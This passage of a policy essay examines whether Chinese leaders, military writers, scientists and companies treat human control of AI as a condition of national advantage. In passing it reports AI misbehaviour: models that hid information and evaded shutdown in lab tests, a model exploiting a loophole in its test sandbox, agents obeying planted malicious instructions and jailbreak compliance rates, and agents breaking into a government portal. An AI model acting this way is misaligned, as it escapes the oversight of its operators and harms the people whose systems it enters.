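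But political control and control of AI can work against each other. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two members of the Central Military Commission, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, leaving Xi and one other person on the commission. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what their leaders want to hear, and that those reports become data for the systems that advise commanders on readiness and supply. Targeting systems that rely on sensors would be less affected by false reports. *PLA Daily* printed 77 articles on AI and data quality in 2025, up from nine in 2018, and has increasingly covered fabricated data. Lim found no article that linked the two subjects through the purges.

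He acknowledges that his silence test cannot distinguish officers who have missed the problem from officers who are not allowed to mention it. He also gives no example of bad reports misleading an AI system. If he is right, however, a leadership that tightened its hold on the army could end up with less reliable AI, which would count against treating "control" as a single quality that makes a state stronger.

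### China's position at the United Nations

Chinese diplomats began to turn the principle into an international rule before Xi spoke of loss of control. On 13 December 2021 the disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Zhu Rongsheng (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a Tsinghua report on military AI and US–China cooperation, describes it as a proposal for maintaining international stability in an age of intelligent machines. In the position paper, China asks governments, especially large powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also asks them to keep the relevant weapons under human control, so that people can stop them at any time.

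This is a limit on use, and the request about advantage treats military superiority as something to restrain. How much the limit rules out depends on what China would ban. In 2018 its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper described "unacceptable" weapons as having five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, that it kills indiscriminately, and that it learns to exceed its designers' expectations. A drone that chose its own targets but had a working off switch would not fit that description.

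Under this definition, the control that makes a weapon permissible is nearly the same control that a military needs to win with it. No competent commander wants a weapon that he cannot recall and that kills his own troops as readily as the enemy's, so promising not to use one sacrifices almost no military advantage. Promising not to use machines that select targets well without a person's approval would sacrifice more, but the definition leaves those machines out.

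The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 China's deputy UN ambassador, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. Xu and Yang described similar dangers to Chinese officers in 2020, so the argument is not made only to foreign audiences.

The wording can still differ by audience. When the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised American military AI in March 2026, the English version of his answer included a sentence requiring human control of all relevant weapon systems. The Chinese version that Tencent News printed beside it has only the looser demand that people should lead (由人主导) in military uses of AI. A translator may have added familiar wording from the 2021 paper, so this is weak evidence of a double standard. Even so, foreign readers of that answer saw a firmer commitment than Chinese readers did.

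Some Chinese scholars want both rules on military AI and stronger forces. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding and Jiang (2025) study how American military AI affects China-US strategic stability. They recommend that China greatly improve its own intelligentized combat capability, promote a global framework for governing AI in weapons, and look for common ground with the United States. They treat these as parallel aims and do not make Chinese restraint depend on a rule or Chinese strength depend on control.

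### The understandings in Lima and Shenzhen

In Lima in 2024, Xi and President Biden reached an understanding that humans would keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding is narrower than the UN position but much clearer. It does not cover the systems that inform the decision, so a president could order a launch because a faulty algorithm had reported incoming missiles and still comply with it. An author in Bresnick's sample warned that unexplainable AI would be risky in early warning as well as in nuclear command.

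The account of the Shenzhen meeting that Bessent gave CNBC goes further because it covers all military decisions made with AI. Without a written text, it is unclear whether he was describing a separate agreement or adding his own military interpretation to Xi's general appeal for human control.

Neither leader has explained which decisions a person must take. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed clear limits are needed. He thought that without them, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also complained that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war, which makes it hard to say what the limits should be.

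### Deciding faster than the enemy

All these principles are hardest to uphold when decisions must be fast. Liao says the PLA wants AI to quicken its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Wang and colleagues found the same aim throughout Chinese military writing, which concentrates on the "kill chain" (杀伤链), the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. *PLA Daily* printed one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen the kill chain, by authors from the Academy of Military Sciences, the National Defense University and operational units. Major General Zeng Haiqing has written of intelligent systems that make "instant kills" possible by shortening the cycle in which a force observes, decides and acts.

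Every human approval in that cycle takes time. Chinese writers have mostly dealt with this by changing what approval means. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, reported that PLA writers expected joint decisions by people and machines to become normal, with AI exercising some of the command itself. Lim describes a progression in *PLA Daily* from having a person take part in each decision to having a person watch and be able to step in. Under the second arrangement, the commander gives the machine limited freedom and keeps the authority to intervene. This satisfies China's definition at the UN because he can still stop the weapon, but he may not have time to do so if an engagement lasts seconds.

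*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in *PLA Daily* in January 2025, addresses this most directly. Both authors are at the National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, a former major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They ask whether an army can give artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities, the authority to fire. If it cannot, they write, the weapons will deter far less, but if it can, machines with no stake in human life will decide who dies. The first case reverses the idea that power depends on control, because the army gives up some power by keeping control.

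Rong and Hu nevertheless conclude that AI must stay under human control and that developers must "align" it with human values. They argue that people may misuse it in anger, that it inherits bias from its training, and that nobody can hand every ethical and political decision to a machine. They do not argue that AI under human control would fight better, and they doubt whether such control is possible, citing Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he knows of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one.

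Chinese military writers therefore treat control as a condition of victory for ordinary weapons and advisers, which are useful only if they do roughly what a commander wants. Once machines can win faster without the commander, effectiveness is no longer a reason to keep him in charge, and only the limit on use remains. China has plainly accepted that limit for the decision to use nuclear weapons. For conventional war, its officers affirm the principle while the PLA works to shorten the time available for applying it. Rong and Hu also call for stronger oversight, but they give priority to learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it.

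## Scholars, advisers and company heads on whether control comes first

Some of China's best-known AI scientists argue that safety must come before superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect. They cite the danger to humanity and seldom mention China's position relative to other countries. Chinese executives and engineers are more inclined to favor catching up with the United States first, or pursuing power and safety together. Scholars of international relations write about lasting national advantage from AI, but they attribute it mainly to home-grown technology.

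### Zeng Yi's case for safety first

Zeng Yi would rather slow down a little for the sake of safety. He works for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He made his case in the January 2026 *People's Daily* interview *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (roughly "Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"). The interviewer was Peng Fei, one of the newspaper's own commentators. His involvement gives the subject some standing, though much less than an article under the paper's collective "commentator" byline would.

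In the English excerpts that China Daily printed, Zeng treats artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as different in kind. He regards the first as an information-processing tool that comes close to human ability. He thinks the second would develop a consciousness of its own, that people would not understand many of its thoughts, and that it would be "less controllable". If its goals departed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. Developers now teach models human values mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the preferred ones. Zeng expects this method to fail with superintelligence. He concludes that safety must be the "first priority", and that developers should not lower guardrails for fear that they will weaken a model.

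The claim about consciousness is the easiest part to doubt, but the argument can do without it, as Zhong Yan's paper-clip example showed.

Zeng's remedy is for superintelligence to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, because he doubts that rules imposed from outside will be enough. A machine that behaved well for its own reasons might be safe, but nobody would be directing it, so it would not meet Xi's requirement that AI must always be under human control.

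Zeng comes closest to addressing national advantage when he discusses the race to superintelligence. He says that creating the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for all humanity will. This implies that a country that built one alone would have an unsafe superintelligence. Zeng concludes that countries with advanced AI have a greater obligation to prevent reckless development, but he stops short of saying that the winner of the race would gain nothing.

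Zeng spoke more directly about control at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. According to the news site Guancha, in *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”* (2026), he said that "we must never forget our responsibility, which is to control AI" (我们绝不能忘记我们的责任，即控制AI). He said there had always been a risk that AI would replace people and drive them extinct, because nobody has yet found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. He also argued that no one can ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, so people should never use AI to make decisions for them.

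This is a very broad limit on use. The reasoning is weaker than in the January interview, because people delegate decisions to human advisers even though none of them is perfectly safe either. A narrower limit, covering only irreversible decisions, would be easier to defend. Part of Zeng's fear is closer to dependence on AI than to a runaway system. He warned that if people want to give up their own responsibility, the moment for loss of control will have arrived.

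He had already given almost the same warning about extinction in a briefing to the UN Security Council, where he added that giving superintelligence practical reasons to protect people "may take decades". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the briefing and notes that he signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. MIRI, an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection is weak evidence of how many Chinese scientists agree with him.

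### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Zeng signed three of the joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Two of the series' four founders are Chinese. Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The other two founders are Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

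The table gives the main wording from each meeting. Its sources are the organisers' website (IDAIS), Futurism (for the exact text from Venice) and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | What the scientists wrote or asked for | What they want controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Global action to stop "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity" | The development of AI |
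| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can autonomously copy or improve itself, seek power or deceive its creators, or that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks | Model behaviour and misuse |
| Venice, September 2024 | "Loss of human control or malicious use" could be catastrophic "for all of humanity" | Model behaviour and misuse |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some systems already show the "propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts"; developers must submit to safety tests and monitoring | Model behaviour |
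| London, 2026 | States should together prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse; loss of control is among "the broader set of challenges ahead" | Mainly misuse |

Under the Venice phrase "for all of humanity", the victims would include the winner of an AI race. A reader could infer from this, as from *Qiushi*'s November warning, that control is a condition of advantage, but the scientists had little reason to say so. They wanted governments to treat AI safety as a "global public good" and work on it together, and an appeal to national advantage would have encouraged each government to think about its own lead.

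The Beijing statement is the strictest of the five because it would ban building certain systems, while most Chinese limits apply only to using them. Six months later, TC260's first AI safety framework listed two of the same dangers, self-copying and seeking power, but did not propose a ban. Foreign researchers were already discussing both dangers, so the overlap is weak evidence that TC260 drew on the statement.

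By London the emphasis had shifted to misuse. The signatories expected that within a year people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states now have. As with most of Chen Yixin's threats, the AI would be obeying its user, so the remedy is to control access to the model and strengthen its safeguards against misuse. This danger is nearer than superintelligence and, for most governments, easier to act on.

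The founders asked for different things at the start. CHAI, Russell's research centre, published an account of the Oxford meeting, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, in which Bengio wants developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI. Russell adds that those who cannot do so cannot build it. Yao calls for scientists to work together as a global community, and Zhang for governments and companies to "invest heavily" in safety research. Bengio and Russell were asking for control first, while a government could follow Yao's and Zhang's advice without slowing AI development. However, CHAI chose the quotations, and Yao and Zhang both later signed the stricter Beijing text.

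Yao has since become blunter. MIRI quotes him as saying that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". In Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he notes that several experts expect AI to become hard to control once it is smarter than people, and says that people worldwide can enjoy a better life as long as safety governance is done well. He also sees a more local benefit, as he thinks Shanghai could attract foreign experts and become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety.

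Zhang's proposals also assume that development will continue. At a forum that Concordia AI held during the World AI Conference, he listed loss of control and existential risk from artificial general intelligence among his concerns and suggested five safety measures, including a tiered system of governance. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, said at the same forum that he wanted models whose reasoning people can interpret, technical standards, international cooperation, and control over the models' "value orientations", a phrase that could cover political content as well as safe behaviour.

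### How close these scientists are to the government

Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, probably has the best access to officials. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important external adviser to the State Council. The report groups him with Yao and with Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, as "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea inside the system until officials adopt it. MIRI lists Xue, Yao and Zeng among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in international AI safety work.

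The government has therefore put people with these worries in prominent positions. That is stronger evidence of official interest than any one interview, but it does not show that officials accept the scientists' order of priorities. Xue and Zhang also helped to plan an international research agenda, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which has a whole part on monitoring AI systems and intervening in them. Laboratories can work through such an agenda while they build more powerful models.

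Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo at its April 2025 session on AI, is the clearest link to the top leadership. Three months later, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, he warned at a public conference in Shanghai that AI that repeatedly improves itself could escape control. The speech does not prove that he told the Politburo the same thing. If he did, its members had heard about one of the main scenarios of AI safety research by the spring of 2025.

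Most reports of officials' reactions come from the scientists' side. After the Beijing dialogue, the scientists met senior officials and company heads, and IDAIS writes that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. IDAIS doesn't name the officials, and hosts can easily express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, both signed the Shanghai statement, but their signatures do not commit the academy. In 2026 its president, Yu Xiaohui, published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article on the frontier of AI and the competition over it, in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. In it he repeated Xi's view that speeding up AI development is a strategic question for China, a position compatible with the Shanghai statement.

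### Eric Xu on catching up first

Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), rotating chairman of the telecoms and chip company Huawei, has given the best-known version of the argument for catching up. On 17 September 2026, five days after Dario Amodei's essay, reporters at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai asked him about the American calls to slow AI down.

*Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, a Reuters report in The Standard, gives Xu's answer in English. He said American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, so they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese companies cannot. Chinese developers therefore "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too. In a Chinese account, IT Home's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), he added that they might then come to feel as the Americans do. In both versions he called for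 a balance between driving development and managing risk, echoing the usual official formula. The Chinese headline omits his "maybe" and states that China's weaker models need to speed up.

Xu does not deny the danger, but he argues that people cannot manage a risk they cannot observe. He is partly right, because a laboratory cannot learn much about deception from a model too weak to deceive anyone. But Chinese developers can also learn from American accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which the *Qiushi* website had explained to its readers eight weeks earlier. If the danger is a permanent loss of control, as Zeng and Yao fear, a company that waits until it feels the risk may act too late.

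Chinese developers have also begun to see some of these problems in their own systems. According to The Korea Times, a recent paper from DeepSeek, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". The American firm Frontier Security found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test.

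Huawei also has a commercial reason to prefer speed. It is the main Chinese supplier of computing equipment for training advanced models, and Xu said the same day that it could not make enough to meet domestic demand. It expects as many as 900 billion AI agents to be active by 2035. China's plans for autonomously controllable chips depend heavily on Huawei, but it is not a government agency. Xu's remarks are good evidence of what a favoured company can say in public but weaker evidence of policy, even though they resemble the foreign ministry's position.

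In November 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that Americans pursue artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, while China concentrates on using AI to get things done, for example in mines and cement works, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei’s Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute*. On this view, control matters for AI as it does for any industrial machine, and the question of whether it must come before superintelligence hardly arises.

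The engineers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2026 gave reasons like Xu's. In the report, which Mint carried, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab offered two explanations for their calm. Qian said that American progress is faster and closer to the frontier, so people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things, and that Chinese researchers lack the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. The first explanation supports Xu, but the second undermines him, because researchers who do not look for a risk will not notice it however good their models become. The newspaper did not name the engineers or say how many it interviewed, so their views cannot be taken as representative of Chinese researchers in general.

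Some Chinese commentators go beyond calling the danger distant. Hall, Pan and Baptista, in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, report that researchers and state media in China described a slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead. According to IT Home, Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, claimed at a technology conference that nobody in China talks about AI doom, although the *People's Daily* had printed Zeng's interview months before.

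In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism", 2025), Qi Haotian of Peking University classifies relations between countries over AI by how high a risk is and how easily people can identify it. He argues that when countries perceive different levels of risk, they become unequally willing to cooperate and take unequal safety measures, which makes friction between them more likely. Xu's answer is an example of this. If Chinese companies perceive less risk than American ones, they will accept fewer restraints, and Americans will then have less reason to accept their own.

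### Tang Jie on self-improving AI and "extreme safety governance"

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist and co-founder of Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), one of China's leading AI companies, wants to advance AI and make it safe at the same time. In July 2026 he told employees that the company would spend the next two years on the "Touch High Project", which will build AI systems that can improve themselves, Mint reports. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions, a process people still cannot observe well.

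This is an extreme case of pursuing capability and control in parallel. Tang proposes to develop self-improving AI, the route by which Zheng Nanning thought AI might escape control, while funding better ways to understand the results. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the research needs advanced systems to study and a company at the frontier has both the systems and the money. But people who put control first want each step in capability to wait for proof that the previous one is safe. In the account of Tang's plan, nothing has to wait for the safety research to succeed, and a system that changes itself could make the findings out of date.

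Leaders of his company had also endorsed a stricter position. Zhang Peng, its chief executive, signed the Beijing statement in 2024, which included a ban on AI that can autonomously improve itself, and Tang signed the Venice statement that September. Whether the new project breaks the ban depends on what "autonomously" means. If people approve every round of improvement, and their approval is more than a formality, Tang could say that the company has kept its promise.

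Tang's plan may be less unusual than it sounds. According to the Korea Times, Qian argues that China is further along with self-improving AI than many people in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

Z.AI has close ties to the state's research system. According to the Beijing municipal government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026), it grew out of a research group in Tsinghua's computer science department and is now a listed company. At the end of the month in which Tang announced the project, the city praised the company's latest model for its coding and its ability to work on long tasks. This praise shows official support for the company, but not that anyone in government had approved a plan for self-improving AI.

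### Strategists on lasting advantage

American debates about AI often include the idea of a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could never reverse it. A Chinese strategist who argued that only a state in control of its AI could enjoy such a lead would be stating the condition of advantage in full. Several Chinese scholars have discussed lasting advantage from AI, but they base it on factors other than control.

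Zhou Li is the most direct about the stakes. In *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance", 2026), an essay on a Shanghai news site, he writes that whoever holds the initiative in AI development can win the edge in future international competition (谁能占据人工智能发展的主动，谁就能赢得未来国际竞争的先机). He later calls safe, reliable and controllable AI a "bottom line" that all sides share, but does not connect the two claims. He does call something a "prerequisite" (前提) for competing over the next generation of large models, but it is stable, cheap and green electricity, which he says is becoming an important one.

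Zhou is aware of the danger. He describes laboratory experiments in which advanced models drifted from their goals, hid information and tended to evade instructions to shut down, and he urges vigilance as agents grow more capable. But he treats this as a safety matter, separate from the contest between countries, which he sees as a matter of technology and energy.

In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”？*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asks whether AI will push a rising China and an established America into war, as the Thucydides trap theory would predict. She expects "symbiotic competition", in which the two remain rivals but shared supply chains, common risks and contacts between scientists hold them back from open conflict. She recommends that China build a "sustainable advantage" (可持续优势) by improving its own technology, taking part in global governance and deepening international cooperation. The first of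 these is close to an ownership condition. She treats shared risk from AI as a reason for both countries to show restraint, but she does not treat control of the technology as a source of strength for either.

In *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力* ("Intelligent Weapons: A New Driver of International Power Struggles," 2020), Huang Zhong of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies expected a country with a decisive lead in military AI to be more willing to use, or threaten to use, strategic nuclear weapons to gain an overall advantage. The country facing defeat might then turn to tactical nuclear weapons to recover the initiative locally. In this account, war becomes more dangerous because the leading country's AI works well.

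Other scholars doubt that anyone can gain a decisive advantage in AI. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), warn against treating AI like nuclear technology. They think the comparison hides differences in how the two technologies work, and that a Cold War picture of two superpowers leaves out everyone else. ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026), a discussion note based on research at Google DeepMind, finds that the path to superintelligence will probably not be an instantaneous "intelligence explosion", because shortages of data and energy will hold back the rapid growth in computing. If so, rivals would have time to respond, and governments would have more time to establish control.

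Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that defining the dangers of AI has become a way for countries to compete. When Americans emphasise existential risk from the most advanced models, she writes, they make their own companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. She advises companies to avoid "winner-takes-all thinking" and says that true competitive advantage comes from strengths rooted in local innovation. Her argument helps explain why a Chinese strategist might hesitate to say that control comes first, since the country that defines control could decide who meets the standard. But it does not show that the danger is small, and she accepts that solid technical research and practical safeguards remain essential.

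Xiao Qian, a vice-dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue Lan directs, thinks it is no longer enough to ask who is winning the AI race. In *Beyond the AI race* (2026), which CISS republished from China Daily, she lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks, biological misuse and military instability as problems that no country can manage alone. Like the scientists in Venice, she sees the risk of losing control as a reason for China and the United States to cooperate.

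These scholars write for themselves, but the state is interested in their subject. The national social science fund supported Cai's article and the one by Su and Jia, which shows that officials wanted research on AI and world politics, though not that they agreed with the conclusions. CISS has a more practical connection to policy through its dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington, which began in October 2019. Its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published in June, welcomed the Chinese and U.S. leaders' decision, made at their meeting in Beijing in May, to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

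## What China does: pace, enforcement and releases

Chinese regulators hold AI products back before release, mostly because of what the products might tell the public. Chinese developers have also accepted delays and weaker hardware in order to use domestic chips. It is much harder to find a Chinese model that anyone delayed or refused because people might be unable to stop it. This matters because, if Chinese leaders believed that uncontrollable AI adds nothing to national strength, they would sometimes give up speed or a product to get control, and outsiders would probably see some of those sacrifices.

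### What regulators check before release

The 31 risks in the cyberspace regulator's 2025 safety standards fall into five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two concern wrong or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical advice and industrial control. None concerns a model that deceives its testers, copies itself or resists shutdown.

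The pass marks also suit tests of content better than tests of behaviour. Assessors, who may work for the company itself, draw at least 1,000 questions from its test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set that it should answer, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. A 90% pass rate makes some sense for offensive answers, since each does its harm separately, but it would be alarmingly low for keeping an agent inside its permissions.

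Registration of generative AI services continues at a steady pace. Headlines on the financial news site Yicai report three new registrations in Shanghai at the start of June 2026, two in Beijing in mid-July and two more in Shanghai in September. These announcements cover only completed registrations, so outsiders would not know if a regulator had quietly told a company to fix a dangerous model.

Enforcement has followed similar priorities. In April 2025 the regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and in June it reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign's targets included tools for cloning people's faces and voices without consent, unregistered services and unlabelled AI-generated material. These are real harms, but in most cases the software does what its user wants.

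Catherine Thorbecke's Bloomberg column in The Korea Times calls Chinese AI regulation "burdensome" but also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 large language models in the country. Both can be true because the rules mainly burden services offered to the public, and burden training much less.

### Delays for the sake of Chinese chips

Hardware problems reportedly caused the best-known delay of a Chinese model. In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use them instead of chips from the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model.

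Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that Washington lets China buy under licence, may reflect a similar choice. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese try to build their own chips. He thinks they are probably many years behind in doing so, but he has an interest in presenting American export policy as a success. Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November 2026.

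If Bessent is right, China is accepting slower progress in return for owning its technology. A condition that actually shapes policy should lead to this kind of sacrifice, and this one matches the ownership condition in Xi's April 2025 remarks. Neither the trade-off nor Xi's condition involves a worry that a model might disobey.

### Limits on open-weight models

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. After that, the developer cannot recall a model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Publishing the weights therefore ends the developer's control and, in practice, the Chinese state's. It does not by itself break a rule that AI must stay "under human control", because each copy still has a human operator.

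Moonshot AI announced its powerful open-weight model Kimi K3 to coincide with Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai on human control of AI. DigiChina's editors thought the timing looked coordinated. If officials did coordinate it, they saw no conflict between the speech and the release.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explained in the same forum why they might not. She noted speculation that Chinese companies would soon have to stop publishing their models, because frontier training is expensive and the risks of release grow with a model's power. But she read Xi's speech as a sign that China was not ready to abandon open source. She called China's popular free models a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, especially while Americans offer few cheap, open alternatives. In her account, China gains influence by giving up control of its models, which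 is nearly the opposite of treating control as a condition for advantage.

Rebecca Arcesati left open whether the motive for restricting foreign access to Chinese models was alignment or fear of leaking know-how. The design of any restriction would help to show which. If the government feared what a model might do, it would set a threshold based on dangerous abilities and apply it to Chinese users too, since a model that escapes its operator is as dangerous in China as abroad. If it feared leaks, it would bar only foreigners. The reports refer to foreign access, which is weak evidence that the motive is leakage.

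Even a company that stopped publishing its weights might have no safety motive, because selling access to a private model brings in more money.

### What testers have measured

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has come closest to setting a written condition on building AI. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI that sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models can be released routinely, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and restricted release, and developers should suspend development or release of red-zone models. No law requires companies to follow the framework.

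The laboratory applied the framework to recent Chinese and American models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), testing them in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-copying and collusion between AI systems. No model reached the red zone. Most were yellow for persuasion, and some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were yellow for deception or self-copying. All were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled research. The researchers could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical weapons.

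The cyberattack result predates Anthropic's Mythos and doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do. The framework is more lasting evidence, because in it Chinese researchers name in advance the point at which a developer should stop. Below that point, the laboratory follows what it calls the "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should rise together, like a line at 45 degrees. Safety is a goal alongside capability until the red line, where it becomes a condition for going further. The reason for that condition is the size of the harm, whichever country suffers it.

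Chinese companies have scored badly in outside reviews. For its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade seven companies. The 33 indicators included risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. DeepSeek and Zhipu, now Z.AI, both received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. In the winter edition, Z.AI and DeepSeek rose to a D, level with the American companies Meta and xAI, and Alibaba entered with a D-.

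The institute acknowledged that self-regulation and public disclosure are less customary in China, where the state already regulates AI. The grades therefore partly measure how much a company publishes. But the disclosure gap still matters, because when a company publishes no threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it would ever stop.

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu signed commitments under which companies would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. This condition is as explicit as any in the debate. Signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and Zhipu missed the deadline.

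Direct tests of behaviour are more informative than grades. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. They were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by a third party. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The agency works for China's main rival and had a reason to look for faults, but the agents' tendency to follow a third party's instructions is close to the second half of Li Qiang's definition of loss of control, because an agent that does so is no longer under its user's direction. Since then at least one Chinese model has also got round the limits of a test environment.

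### Matching Mythos

Early in 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a system that can find security flaws in software automatically. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.AI claimed to have done so.

Fearing a rival's hacking tool is different from fearing the loss of control over one's own. A government alarmed by Mythos could reasonably want an equivalent to find the holes in Chinese networks before an attacker did, and it could also have judged such a system controllable enough to use. But the newspaper described a push for capability with no test of control, and the foreign ministry refused to join a slowdown a month after Z.AI's announcement. The newspaper's account and the ministry's refusal are both consistent with a government that expects to gain from a powerful system before anyone has solved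 the problem of controlling it.

The clearest example of funding for control also comes from Z.AI, in Tang Jie's plan for "extreme safety governance", but this is only a promise the company made to its own employees.

### The US-China dialogue and the incident channel

China has gone further in diplomacy. The Chinese and US governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesman places it "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". UDN reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. The governments may have chosen this channel only because it was already established and trade negotiators have their leaders' trust. But the choice means AI is discussed alongside tariffs and chip controls, so either side can offer concessions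 on AI in exchange for concessions on other issues.

Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced a formal agreement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold its next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The announcement did not define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer the channel on each side.

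The channel could be useful after an incident like the one in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing would need to know quickly whether this was an accident or an attack, and it would find a denial from Washington easier to believe if it came over a channel both sides had already used. China would be in an equally awkward position if it had to explain an accident in one of its own laboratories.

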